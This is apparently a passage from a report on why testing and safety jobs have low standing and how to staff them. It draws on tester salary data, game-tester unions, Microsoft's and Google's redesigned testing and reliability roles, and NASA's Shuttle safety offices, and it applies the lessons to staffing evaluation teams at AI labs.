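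Comparing students' complaints with those of working testers helps reconcile the two positions. In India, 27% of students and 9% of testers mentioned tedium. In Canada, tedium and lack of creativity made up 50% of the drawbacks that students listed and 17% of those that professionals listed. Second-class standing made up 17% of the students' list and 24% of the professionals' list, and poor career prospects made up another 22% of the professionals' list. Students seem to expect more boredom and less poor treatment than testers experience. Some of the difference may arise because people who find testing dull are less likely to become testers.

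If this is right, the effect of better information depends on what students learn. A university course would show them the tasks, which might attract them. A few months in a test team would also show them who gets invited to design meetings, which might put them off. None of these researchers followed students into their first jobs to see which kind of knowledge mattered more, so the disagreement is unresolved. It matters to an AI lab because a good recruiting campaign is enough to correct a myth, but if complaints about how testers are treated are accurate, the lab has to change the job.

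### What testers earn

Many students expect testing to pay well. In the Emirates, 38% listed money as an advantage and 7% as a drawback, and in Malaysia the figures were 29% and 6%. Practitioners are less optimistic. In the 2023 survey, 27% said testing pays less than other software jobs, while 16% called the pay competitive.

In the United States, software testers earn less than software developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median salary in May 2025 at $104,300 for software quality assurance analysts and testers and $135,980 for software developers, a difference of 23%. The difference is similar among the best-paid tenth of each occupation, who earned more than $167,010 as testers and more than $214,670 as developers.

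These figures don't show what the same engineer would earn in each job. The bureau doesn't adjust them for experience, education or location, and some employers prefer developers with a master's degree. Its category of developers also includes engineers who plan whole systems and direct other people's work, including that of testers. When a tester learns to program well and moves into development, her higher salary is counted among developers' salaries. At employers that have merged testing into engineering, as Microsoft did, many of the people who test software probably count as developers.

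The gap also depends heavily on the industry:

| Industry | Developers | Testers | Testers earn less by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $136,330 | $129,930 | 5% |
| Finance and insurance | $135,460 | $104,260 | 23% |
| Computer systems design | $132,050 | $99,960 | 24% |
| Software publishers | $164,550 | $101,070 | 39% |

Manufacturers pay testers almost as much as developers, which would be hard to explain if software companies simply valued checking less than building. Testers in manufacturing may do more demanding work, such as testing the software inside machines. Or manufacturers may value testing more because a fault in a machine costs more to repair than a fault in a website. The figures don't show which explanation is correct.

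Testers earn less than developers, which conflicts with the simplest version of the status argument. If testers could just as easily get developers' jobs, they should get higher pay to make up for their low standing. Either many of them couldn't get a developer's job at the same level, or they prefer testing enough to accept less money, or employers can't tell which testers deserve more. Finding out which would require comparing development and testing offers made to the same person, as Stern did with job offers to biologists.

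The figures also allow a rough check of the prediction that good checkers have less to gain than good builders. If employers rewarded excellence only in builders, salaries should be more spread out among developers than among testers. The spread is nearly the same, with the 90th-percentile salary 60% above the median for testers and 58% above it for developers. Seniority, location and employer probably account for much of the spread in both occupations, so these figures neither support nor refute the prediction.

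### Video-game testers and their union

Some video-game testers have responded to low pay and standing by unionising instead of leaving. *Microsoft just got its first U.S. labor union* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that most of about 300 testers at ZeniMax, the Microsoft-owned publisher of *The Elder Scrolls* and *Fallout*, had chosen to join the Communications Workers of America. The article's headline quoted a description of such jobs as traditionally "treated poorly, paid very little, and treated as replaceable cogs".

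Part of the problem is contract work. Game companies often rely on contractors, who tend to have lower pay, fewer benefits and less stability than the employees beside them, according to NABET-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*. While negotiating its first contract, the union brought in 77 contract workers at ZeniMax. According to CWA's article of the same title, 23 would get permanent full-time jobs and the other 54 would become temporary employees once the union and Microsoft had a final contract. They would also get paid holidays and sick leave.

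After about two years of negotiations, ZeniMax Media and CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. and Communications Workers of America* (2025) took effect on June 19, 2025 and runs until April 30, 2028. Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* reported that it was Microsoft's first union contract in the United States. PCGamesInsider.biz's *ZeniMax Workers United and Microsoft sign tentative labour agreement*, citing Bloomberg, reported that wages would rise 13.5% from July 1. The deal also set new minimum salaries, protected testers from arbitrary dismissal and gave them a grievance procedure. The union's account, Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract*, also lists upgraded positions and professional development.

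The contract also guarantees testers a place in the credits of the games they work on. This costs Microsoft almost nothing, but it addresses the complaint about recognition more directly than a pay rise would. Testers can also show the credit to their next employer. The terms reported by the union and the press cover pay, job security and credit, and none of them lets testers delay a release.

Bad conditions in game testing also don't prove that the jobs are hard to fill. Jessee Leese, a tester on the union's bargaining committee, said in WTOP's *Microsoft reaches union agreement for workers at Rockville-based ZeniMax* (2025) that people who make games are "too often exploited for their passion and creativity". If enough people love games, a studio can fill its testing jobs for years despite poor terms, including low pay and low standing, much as a lab might hire people who care about AI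 risk for lower pay. Without turnover figures from before and after the contract, it is unclear whether it has made ZeniMax's testers stay longer.

Other testers at Microsoft have since ratified union contracts, those at Raven Software in August 2025 and those at Blizzard's Albany and Austin offices in January 2026, according to CWA District 6's *Blizzard Quality Assurance Workers Ratify Video Game Union Contract With Microsoft* (2026).

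### AI tools and the testing job

The ZeniMax testers also negotiated over AI. Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA collective bargaining yields first-of-its-kind tentative agreement with Microsoft* describes six principles that commit the company to "human-centered" uses of AI. Testers have reason to want such terms because AI tools can now write test cases, generate test data and help find the cause of a failure.

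It is still uncertain how far the tools will replace testers. *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 people involved in testing, 34 of whom had used generative AI for it. Almost all (94%) agreed at least somewhat that the tools save time or effort. But 75% said the results are hard to evaluate or trust, and 67% named incorrect results as one of the three most important risks. People who had used the tools named this risk more often than people who hadn't (74% against 60%). One head of testing preferred a few good tests to "hundreds of bad or irrelevant test cases".

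This was another small study of volunteers, and it measured opinions rather than jobs. The answers date from May and June 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. In projections last updated in August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects US testing jobs to grow 6% between 2025 and 2035, slower than the 10% for developers but faster than the 3% for all occupations. It expects AI products to add to the demand for both developers and testers, because these products are also software and need testing.

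Dasanayake and colleagues leave open whether AI will reduce the total work of testing or shift it from writing tests to checking tests that a model has written. If the work shifts, testers may escape some of the tedium that puts students off, but they may also find it harder to get credit. Managers can see a suite of tests that a tester has written, but rejecting a model's bad tests mostly prevents problems that managers never see.

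## How Microsoft and Google redesigned testing and operations jobs

Testers complain more about their pay, promotion prospects and lack of say in releases than about their tasks. Employers can change all three, and Microsoft and Google both tried. Microsoft created a job for testers who program, gave it a better career path and then abolished the job. Google hired programmers as testers and later turned them into toolmakers. Separately, Google put software engineers in charge of keeping its services running and let them stop new releases when a service failed too often.

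Nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked at the two companies, often writing from memory. Their accounts are a good source on the rules and on how colleagues talked about the jobs, but a weaker one on whether the software got better, because they contain almost no figures on faults.

### Microsoft's programmer-testers

Johnston writes in *Software Test Engineers at Microsoft* that the company began with no testers and that all its engineers shared one title and career path. Testing later became a separate occupation. Probably in the 1990s, Microsoft added a new kind of tester, the software development engineer in test (SDET). Manual testers have to repeat their work for every version of a product, whereas an SDET writes a program that repeats it. Orosz (2023) explains in *How Big Tech does Quality Assurance (QA)* that SDETs worked in the same teams as developers and differed only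 in writing test code instead of the code that customers used. Orosz was a developer at Microsoft, so he did not do the job himself.

Microsoft hired many SDETs. Orosz's first team there had 12 developers and six SDETs, and he says that two developers per SDET was common across the company until about 2014. In *Is the software testing role relevant?*, Josyula and Li On Wing (2018) remember the same ratio on their own Microsoft teams. The ratio was one to one in the Office and Windows divisions, according to *Software Testing Cage Match*, a Microsoft blog post by a test manager who had come from Amazon, where the manager had worked with about seven developers per SDET.

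These ratios are a poor measure of how much a company cares about quality. The test manager says that Amazon left some features untested, but that its developers did much of the performance testing and carried pagers so they could fix faults quickly. Amazon also employed manual testers overseas, and people often left them out of the ratio. An AI lab with few evaluators per researcher may likewise have researchers who do much of the testing, or it may just test less.

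According to *Brilliant Career Path For Testers* (Roseberry, 2023), a former employee's recollection, Microsoft originally hired testers at a lower level than developers and stopped promoting them one or two bands below the highest band a developer could reach without becoming a manager. Rank determined pay, so this limit also capped testers' pay.

Some time after 2000, Microsoft put testers on the same career ladder as developers. Everyone started in the same band, and promotion depended on how difficult a person's problems were and how much of the product or the company their work affected. For example, a tester could reach Principal, the highest of the four main bands, by setting testing standards for a whole department. Judging testers by how widely their work is used partly avoids the problem that nobody sees the failures they prevent, because a manager can count the teams using a test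 system without knowing how many disasters it averted. However, this criterion suits people who build test systems better than people who use them carefully.

Testers took years to fill the upper ranks of the new ladder. When it began, Roseberry says, most testers were in the bottom two bands and none was a Principal, while most developers were already in the Senior band and many were Principals. During those years, a graduate comparing the two jobs would have seen few senior testers despite the new ladder.

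### Did good testers leave for development?

The evidence on recruiting is mixed. InformIT's *Introduction to Google Software Testing*, a book chapter by a Google test director who had worked at Microsoft, says that Microsoft gave testing "a place of honor" and that its first director of test attracted talent from all over the world. Redgate's *Developer vs. Tester vs. PM* reprints anonymous comments from a blog about life at Microsoft. One commenter thought testers were easier to hire than developers, while another thought they were much harder to hire because it was difficult to persuade people to take "a crappy job". These are anecdotes, and nobody can check who wrote the comments.

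Microsoft could reportedly hire good testers but lost the best of them to development. Orosz says that some developers looked down on SDETs, and that SDETs knew they would have better prospects as developers. He also quotes a 2004 post in which a member of Microsoft's email server team told potential recruits that an SDET who wanted only to code could become a developer, and that many did.

A small difference in who leaves can seriously weaken a testing department. Suppose 30 of a department's 100 testers are excellent, and 15% of the excellent ones move to development each year while the others stay. The department fills every vacancy at once, but only 30% of the replacements are excellent. After five years, only about 17 of the 100 testers are excellent (30 × 0.895^5), a decline that managers could not detect from vacancy figures.

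Nobody has shown that this happened at Microsoft. The accounts all describe testers moving to development, but they include no transfer records and no measure of how good those testers were. Some may have taken the job as a way into the company and planned to leave testing from the start. The moves fit the explanation that testing is poorly rewarded better than the explanation that testing skills are scarce, since the same people had the skills for both jobs and chose development.

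### Merging testers with developers

By 2014 some teams at Microsoft had begun to blame delays on having separate testers. On Orosz's first team, a developer would hand a finished feature to an SDET, who would find a fault and return it a day later, sometimes several times over. Some developers also wanted the SDETs to write even the smallest tests of the developers' own code. After the SDETs had spent months on a large automated test system without finishing it, developers joined them, and together they got it running in two weeks. Orosz concluded that the team would do better without separate developer and tester roles, although the SDETs may just have had too few people for the project.

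The next team he joined, Skype for Web, released a new version every day. It had six developers and three SDETs on paper, but its managers quietly had all nine write both features and tests. Other web teams did the same, and in mid-2014 Microsoft formally merged the SDET role into a single software engineering role. That July it also announced that it would lay off 18,000 of its 127,000 employees. Most of the cuts were in the Nokia phone division, but Orosz says that many SDET jobs were cut too.

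Brian Harry, a senior Microsoft engineer whom Orosz quotes, gives the most detailed defence of the merger. His division had tens of thousands of automated tests. Running them all took most of a day, and engineers then needed hours to weed out false alarms and days or weeks to repair tests that a legitimate change had broken. Harry blamed much of this on having separate jobs for developers and testers, because developers weren't accountable for faults and had little reason to write code that was easy to test. After the merger, his division replaced almost all the old tests with smaller, faster ones. In 2017 he reported that quality, speed and engineers' satisfaction were beginning to improve.

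When testing is a separate job, developers can work faster by leaving faults for testers to find. Merging the jobs removes that option but brings back the multitask problem. Microsoft relied on holding each engineer responsible for the quality of her own code. This can work for a website that changes every day, because faults often appear within hours and engineers can trace them to a recent change. It would work less well for a fault that appears two years later.

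Critics argue that the remaining tests are shallower. Josyula and Li On Wing, who worked at Microsoft before becoming managers at the property website Zillow, say that teams that share testing concentrate on likely uses of a product and often ignore the unusual ones a specialist would think of. They say companies accept this because a company that runs its software on its own servers can release a change to 1% of users, watch for errors and withdraw it, whereas faults in boxed software used to remain until the next version. Some former Microsoft staff say that Microsoft cut costs and let quality fall.

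Neither side has good evidence. Harry supported the change he was reporting on, Josyula is a test specialist, and none of them gives the number of serious faults that reached customers before and after the merger. Microsoft was also releasing software more often and monitoring it more closely at the time, which could have changed quality whoever did the testing. Web teams merged the jobs earlier than other teams, so comparing the two groups' fault records over the same years would be much more informative. Even Orosz thinks Windows and Microsoft's own tablets need a different approach to quality.

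### Google's software engineers in test

Google had the same trouble with slow manual testing. *From QA to Engineering Productivity* (Shamash, 2016) describes how test cycles grew longer as the company grew, so launches were delayed and engineers found faults late. Google responded by automating its tests, and two jobs emerged: test engineers, who knew the product and decided what to test, and software engineers in test (SETs), who built the systems that ran the tests.

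Whittaker (2011), in *How Google Tests Software*, says that Google's coding requirement for software engineers in test (SETs) was "nearly identical" to the one for developers, that candidates also had to answer testing questions, and that the job was hard to fill. An obvious reason is that each extra requirement shrinks the pool. Another is that anyone who could pass the SET interview could probably also get a developer's job at Google. Raising the hiring standard for a job checking other people's work therefore makes it more important to match developers' pay and prospects.

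In the *Introduction to Google Software Testing*, Whittaker presents Google's small number of testers as a strength. He says that scarcity made testers valued, which kept clever people in the field, and he advises other companies not to hire too many. His blog post allows for a less flattering explanation, that Google couldn't find more SETs and organised its work around the shortage.

Scarcity strengthened the bargaining position of testers. Small projects got none by default, and a development team that wanted testers had to convince them that the project was promising. When a product failed, the first person to hear about it was the developer who had caused the fault, not the tester who had missed it. That reverses the complaint that testers get the blame while developers get the credit. But the arrangement works only if a company can leave some projects without specialist testers. An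 AI lab could do this for a minor feature, but hardly for its most capable new model.

Transfers at Google seem to have been more balanced than at Microsoft. Whittaker (2011), answering a question under his post *The SET Career Path*, said that on his team exactly as many developers had become SETs as SETs had become developers. He gave no totals, so the rates may still have differed. If a team has 50 developers and 10 SETs and two people move each way, 4% of the developers and 20% of the SETs have changed jobs. Still, some developers did choose testing, which would be surprising if everyone at Google had looked down on it.

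Google had less control over what other employers thought. A reader replied to the same post that the job sounded enjoyable, but he had never applied because he feared later employers would see him as "just a tester". An engineer who expects to change companies has to consider how employers elsewhere will regard her job. A single lab can't fix that with its own pay scale, but it can choose the job title.

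In 2016 Google changed the SETs' title. Their tools had cut testing time sharply, but product development had not sped up by the same proportion because other stages had become the bottleneck. The SETs had therefore begun building tools for writing code, releasing it, monitoring it and measuring developers' productivity. Google let them pick a new title, and 91% chose Software Engineer, Tools & Infrastructure (SETI), which drops the word "test". Sironi (2018), whose own title changed, was glad that colleagues would no longer mistake him for "the QA guy".

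The change probably raised the standing of the people doing the job more than that of testing. A tool that helps developers write code faster doesn't provide knowledge about a system or protect against its failures, so a good part of the new job was building software. In *Discomfort as a Tool for Change*, Gladfelter (2017), a SETI, writes that there is "no obvious reason" for the role to exist, since a product's own developers understand its problems best. He defends the role on the grounds that developers are rewarded for work on their own area, while SETIs deal with problems that run across the whole product. Google's careers page now describes this kind of toolmaking under the ordinary title of Software Engineer.

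Test engineers at Google kept their title, and Google Testing Blog says that it became standard for engineers to write tests for their own code. If so, Google made testing a normal part of a respected job, which may protect quality better than a respected testing department would. However, the claim comes from Google's own testing organisation, and the blog gives no fault rates to support it. At an AI lab, a similar reform could move evaluators into building software for training runs and leave fewer people to study what a finished model does.

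### Operations as an engineering job

Running a large online service used to be the job of systems administrators, who installed software, watched for trouble and repaired what broke. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on how the company does this work, describes two problems with that arrangement. The amount of manual work grew with the service, so a company had to keep hiring. Developers also wanted to make changes, while administrators wanted to prevent failures, most of which follow a change. Administrators required long checklists for each launch, and developers called their launches something else to avoid these checks.

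In 2003 Google asked Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, to run a seven-person operations team. He designed the job the way he would want it if he were doing it himself, and it became site reliability engineering (SRE). Site reliability engineers keep services running, mostly by writing software that does what administrators once did by hand.

Google hires 50–60% of its site reliability engineers through its standard process for software engineers. The rest have 85–99% of the skills that process requires, plus expertise that few programmers have, usually in networking or Unix internals. Google says it has found no practical difference in performance between the two groups. The mixed standard widens the pool of candidates without turning the job into a fallback for people who failed to become developers.

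Google also caps the dull part of the job (on-call shifts, support requests and manual tasks) at 50% of a team's time, and engineering projects get the rest. Google tracks how teams spend their hours. If routine work exceeds the cap, managers pass the excess back to the developers who built the system, and those developers may have to take on-call shifts themselves until the load falls. The cap also keeps repairs from crowding out improvements, as they do in the capability trap.

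In *In Conversation*, an interview with Murphy published by Google, Treynor Sloss says that site reliability engineers (SREs) get the same pay as developers and that their promotion rates are "statistically identical". Software engineers in SRE may transfer to development whenever they like, but generally don't. He also used the freedom to move between SRE teams as a threat to developers. If they built something horrible to run, the SREs looking after it would leave, and the developers would have to run it themselves.

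If accurate, the claim about transfers is some of the best evidence that non-building work can keep good people, because skill and employer are the same for both jobs. But Treynor Sloss founded SRE and gives no figures, and "statistically identical" can mean only that the groups were too small to show a real difference. Since at least half of the job is writing software, engineers may also stay because Google removed much of what people dislike about operations work, rather than because they came to respect it. Google changed the pay, tasks and authority together, so it is impossible to say which change mattered most.

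Even so, Google's chapter calls hiring for SRE a continual challenge, because SRE teams compete with product development teams for the same candidates and few people meet the standard. Treynor Sloss says he refused to lower the standard under pressure to hire faster. A checking job can therefore stay vacant for a long time despite equal pay and high standing, as the scarce-skills and high-bar explanations predict.

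### The error budget

Google gave these engineers authority over releases through a rule called the error budget. The managers of a product first decide how reliable it has to be. The target is never 100%, because a user whose own internet connection fails now and then can't tell a perfect service from a nearly perfect one. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows:

error budget = (1 − availability target) × period

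A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. A 99.9% target leaves a budget of 0.1% of that, or 43.2 minutes of complete failure, and a 99.99% target leaves 4.3 minutes. Partial failures count in proportion, so an hour in which half of all requests fail uses 30 minutes of the budget if traffic is steady. Teams can also count requests directly. In Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy*, written for an imaginary online game, a million requests in four weeks allow 1,000 errors with a 99.9% target.

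Developers can release what they like while some of the error budget is left. Under Thurgood's policy, once a service has exceeded its budget for the previous four-week period, the team stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do, the chief technology officer decides.

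The budget makes prevention valuable to developers. Suppose a bad release takes a service down for 10 minutes before engineers withdraw it. A monthly budget of 43.2 minutes covers four such releases. If a site reliability engineer arranges for each release to go to 10% of users first, the same mistake uses only one minute of the budget, which covers 43 bad releases. Developers can then take more risks, and they can see that the engineer's work made this possible. Treynor Sloss says that Google's product divisions choose how to divide their posts between developers and site reliability engineers, and that demand for these engineers has exceeded supply.

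It also solves most of the measurement problem that makes checkers hard to judge. In the earlier example, a manager needed about 112 clean releases to reach ten-to-one odds that a checker was good. A service that handles a million requests and fails on 0.1% of them will have about 1,000 errors, and if the errors are independent, the count will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100. A service that fails twice as often will have about 2,000, so the manager can tell the two apart within a month. Real errors come in clusters, because one outage can cause thousands. This weakens the evidence, but it is still far better than a clean record.

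Because everyone agrees on the target in advance, the engineer who stops a release doesn't have to argue that a particular feature is dangerous. Treynor Sloss says that developers also began to police each other, since one team's badly tested feature could use up the error budget and block another team's launch. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* describes a similar arrangement at a company that makes tools for programmers, where product and infrastructure teams share a budget of 20 minutes every 28 days.

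Developers might still not accept a long freeze unless their managers insist on it, according to Google's chapter. Some disputes at Google went as far as the chief executive. According to Treynor Sloss, senior managers always backed the site reliability engineers, and people eventually stopped appealing. A freeze can also lead to a series of broken releases when it ends, because changes pile up if developers keep writing features during it (Google Cloud, 2018).

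Google has a reputation for reliable services, and error budgets may be part of the reason. But the company has also spent heavily on spare capacity and on systems that repair themselves, and neither the chapter nor the interview compares similar services with and without error budgets.

### What an AI evaluation team could copy

The redesigns differ most in how much power they gave the people who did the checking.

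| | Microsoft's SDETs | Google's SETs and SETIs | Google's site reliability engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring standard | Lower entry level at first, later the same as developers' | Nearly the developers' standard, plus testing questions | Developers' standard, or just below it with rare extra skills |
| Promotion | Lower ceiling at first, later the same ladder | Open to the top, but few had got there by 2011 | Same rates as developers, according to Google |
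| Share of building work | Mostly test software | Test software, later tools of all kinds | At least half the job |
| Power over releases | Customary sign-off | Influence over how a project tests | A freeze once the budget runs out |
| Staffing problem | Reported drift to development | Hard to fill | Hard to fill |

A lab could copy the employment terms without counting any failures. It could put evaluators and monitoring engineers on the same pay scale as model builders, compare promotion rates every year and let people transfer freely. Free transfer risks losing evaluators who would rather build models, but it would show the lab that they have that preference. Microsoft's experience suggests starting early, because a new career ladder with nobody at the top won't impress applicants for several years.

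The cap on routine work would also transfer well to AI labs. Evaluators have to repair old tests and rerun them for each launch, and abuse investigators take turns on call. Google aims for no more than two incidents per on-call shift, so that the engineer has time to find out what went wrong. A lab could set a similar limit and make the product team handle the excess. But it would need to specify what the protected half of the week is for. Otherwise evaluators, whose code can also train models, may end up helping to build the next model.

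The error budget works only if failures are frequent enough to count, the company is willing to tolerate some of them, and it can detect them without relying on the skill of the people it is judging. Many AI risks don't meet these conditions. For example, a failed web request leaves a record however good the engineers are, but a filter can't record the harmful answers it misses.

Some of a lab's safety work meets these conditions. A safeguards team could have an error budget for harmless requests that its classifiers block, since customers complain about those. For common kinds of misuse, the lab could have people review a random sample of conversations. If they read 3,000 and find no harmful answers, the lab can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The lab could base an error budget on that figure. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* points out that a company can use error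 budgets without a separate SRE team.

The method quickly becomes impractical for rarer harms. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million gives serious help to someone building a weapon, reviewers would have to read about three million conversations and find no such case. No one would want to allow a few such cases a month, either. Google's error budget refills because outages end and users come back, but a lab can't take back dangerous instructions once someone has them. Google exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from its rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target.

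In these cases, a lab can still make an agreement in advance. Before testing a model, the lab's managers could set the score at which a release has to wait for stronger safeguards, which would give evaluators authority before a failure occurs. This is harder to enforce than an error budget because a test score only predicts harm, and a product team that wants to launch can say that the test is unrealistic. Thurgood's policy has the chief technology officer settle such disputes, but at an AI lab that person may also be responsible for releasing the model on time.

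## NASA's safety and quality offices before and after the two Shuttle losses

Throughout the Space Shuttle program, NASA had a conflict between safety and schedule because many of the people who checked the spacecraft answered to managers who had to launch it on time. The agency lost two Shuttles, each with seven astronauts aboard. Challenger broke up shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, because hot gas leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, because foam from its fuel tank had damaged the heat shield on its left wing during launch.

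After each loss, official investigators examined NASA's safety staff using internal documents and testimony that outsiders rarely get. But they knew how the flight had ended, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

### Safety staff before Challenger

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. It called one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". In a telephone conference the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, recommended a delay because of the cold. Nobody had thought to invite a safety or quality engineer to the call. The management team that made the main decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

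NASA's Chief Engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency and had a headquarters staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent 10%, together about a third of one full-time job. Many more people did this work at NASA's centres, but the Commission gives no totals. Johnson Space Center, which managed the Shuttle program, had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise on the hardware from Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters.

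Safety and quality staff at headquarters and Marshall shrank while the number of flights grew. NASA had declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and managers apparently thought routine flights needed less checking. The Commission thought routine flights called for more checking, because each flight produced new faults that someone had to understand before the next one. When Challenger launched, staff had not entered O-ring damage from the previous flight in the problem-tracking system.

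The remaining staff had little independence. Marshall's director of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of Shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety and quality groups reported to the managers who prepared the Shuttle for launch.

The clearest warning that NASA's safety and quality offices missed before the Challenger accident was a rise in O-ring damage, which, unlike disasters, was common enough to count. Only one of the first nine flights had damage or a gas leak at the O-rings in the main booster joints, but more than half of the next 16 did. Marshall's quality director told the Commission that, once someone assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page". If the ten flights with these problems had been spread randomly among the 25, there would have been only about a 3% chance of finding one or fewer in the first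 nine. The Commission chose the dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was.

An analyst who noticed the trend might also have found a cause. Technicians had doubled the air pressure they used to test the main joints for leaks, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. The head of the Shuttle program at headquarters had heard that higher pressure would reduce the damage, but by then NASA had used it on four of the boosters' nozzle joints, and all four had damaged seals.

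Safety managers were responsible for some of these failures. In 1983, the safety director at Johnson proposed ending the requirement that project offices report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole program. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system. Marshall's quality staff kept describing the main booster joint as having a working backup seal, even after NASA officially classified it in 1982 as having none. More capable staff might have done better, but the Commission had no evidence that capable engineers had turned these jobs down.

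### Safety staff before Columbia

The Rogers Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and enough staff of its own. NASA created the office and hired George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Rodney lacked direct authority, and safety staff at the centres still depended on other programs for money.

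NASA had several warnings that its safety offices lacked independence. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It called for central funding, which NASA never introduced. In 1996 NASA began to hand much of the Shuttle's operation, including some of the safety work, to a single contractor. A review team concluded in 1999 that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to each launch, so that the group could stop any launch.

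When Columbia was lost, programs were still buying safety services from the centres, so a program's budget affected how much checking it got. The safety engineers' livelihoods depended on the managers whose work they checked. Regulators have tried to solve the same problem in banks with rules on risk officers' pay. The manager of the Shuttle program was responsible for its safety and had a safety staff of one. Others worked on Shuttle safety at the centres and the contractor. One official at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the program and headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

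The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found one person who held at least three safety positions, and concluded that these overlapping roles also disguised a shortage of staff. NASA could therefore have filled every safety position and still had too few people. An AI lab would have the same problem if it made one person responsible for evaluation, monitoring and release assurance.

The number of quality inspections also fell. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that government inspection points at Marshall fell 72%, from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. Contractor inspections there fell 44%, from 821,000 to 461,000. Kennedy cut its government inspections by more than 80%. Staff there had asked for one more review of each main engine before installation, but managers refused for two years because they lacked the people to do it. The board considered these cuts unrelated to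 the loss of Columbia but thought they could contribute to a future accident.

Unlike in 1986, safety staff attended the important meetings during Columbia's last flight. They sat on the team that assessed the foam strike and on the management team above it, but the board describes them as "largely silent". They lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, and in meetings they had to either approve the program's analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information.

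### The NASA Engineering and Safety Center

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended giving NASA's headquarters safety office its own funding and direct control of the Shuttle's safety staff. It also recommended a separate technical authority that would set engineering standards, verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body that could grant waivers. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components or systems it listed as ones whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew.

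NASA's administrator also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), which opened in November 2003 to investigate the agency's hardest technical problems independently. The center had trouble getting staff at first. In NASA's *A Look Back*, which marks the center's 15th year, its director Tim Wilson recalls that "prying resources away from other programs" was "a hard sell". Programs didn't want to give up their best engineers, even for posts that would last no more than five years. The resistance Wilson describes came from managers, not from the engineers themselves, so a higher salary offer would not have overcome it.

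The center attracted experienced people. Its first director, Ralph Roe, had managed Shuttle engineering and was on duty the morning Columbia was lost. Wilson, who had spent more than 15 years in the Shuttle program, joined because the work was new and challenging and because he hoped to help prevent another such loss. Another founding member had worked on life-support systems since 1963, and a third was a retired submarine commander.

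Several features made the job attractive to engineers like these. Roe told Klamper of *Space News* in 2009 that the center had its own budget of about $50 million a year. Fifteen senior engineers with the title NASA Technical Fellow led networks of experts in their fields. These networks had grown from fewer than 100 people to 700, about 80% of them from inside NASA. An expert could therefore help with an investigation without making a career of safety.

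Part of the center's appeal was that staff also got to build things. The center made a full-scale crew module from composite materials and flight-tested a system for pulling a crew away from a failing rocket. Ten engineers with five years' experience or less spent 18 months on the escape system, alongside mentors from the Apollo program. Roe described another project, which could make fuel tanks lighter, as "a performance enhancement". Google made its reliability jobs attractive in much the same way, by including building work.

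Former members of the center moved to other posts in NASA and came back to it for help. Roe later rose to the agency's top engineering post, according to Service to America Medals' *Ralph Roe Jr*. An engineer who worries about leaving the main program may find a five-year post with these prospects easier to accept than a permanent transfer.

The center completed more than 850 assessments in its first 15 years, or about 57 a year. Roe had worried that he would have to look for work, but most of the work came from people who asked for help. This suggests that programs came to value the center, although the evidence comes from its own directors and from the five founding members who were still there after 15 years. NASA gives no figures on applicants or turnover.

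The center's success is also weak evidence that routine quality work can be staffed the same way. The center gave senior engineers difficult and varied problems, whereas a Kennedy inspector had to check the same kinds of parts before every flight. An AI lab could probably persuade a good researcher to spend a month investigating a strange failure in a new model, but finding someone to run the same tests for every release may be much harder.

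### Did low status cause the shortage?

The Columbia board wrote that "careers in safety have lost organizational prestige", but only in a passage about the effects of staff cuts and outsourcing. The passage gives no figures on pay, promotions or applicants, and it suggests that safety careers lost prestige at least partly because NASA had cut the jobs. Low prestige could also lead to cuts, since managers may find it easier to cut a department that few people admire, but neither inquiry tested this.

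The board also described how status affected whose opinions counted during Columbia's flight. Engineers at Kennedy and Langley Research Center, who were outside the main Shuttle program, had little influence on its managers, while a heat-shield expert with an office in the more prestigious program had a great deal. Those who struggled to be heard were mostly ordinary engineers, so this isn't evidence that safety jobs in particular had low status.

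Both inquiries put much more weight on money, reporting lines and the schedule. Budget shortages led to cuts in safety staff before each loss. NASA was trying to fly more often before Challenger, and before Columbia it was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. Most of the recommendations about safety staff concerned independence, funding and authority, and the investigators did not propose raising safety engineers' pay or promoting them faster.

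NASA's experience supports the first step of the argument about AI labs, that successful checking is hard to see. The Shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger was lost and 87 more times before Columbia was, and each run of successes made checking look less necessary. NASA's experience differs from the next step, that good engineers avoid safety jobs, because managers removed many of those jobs, leaving fewer to apply for.

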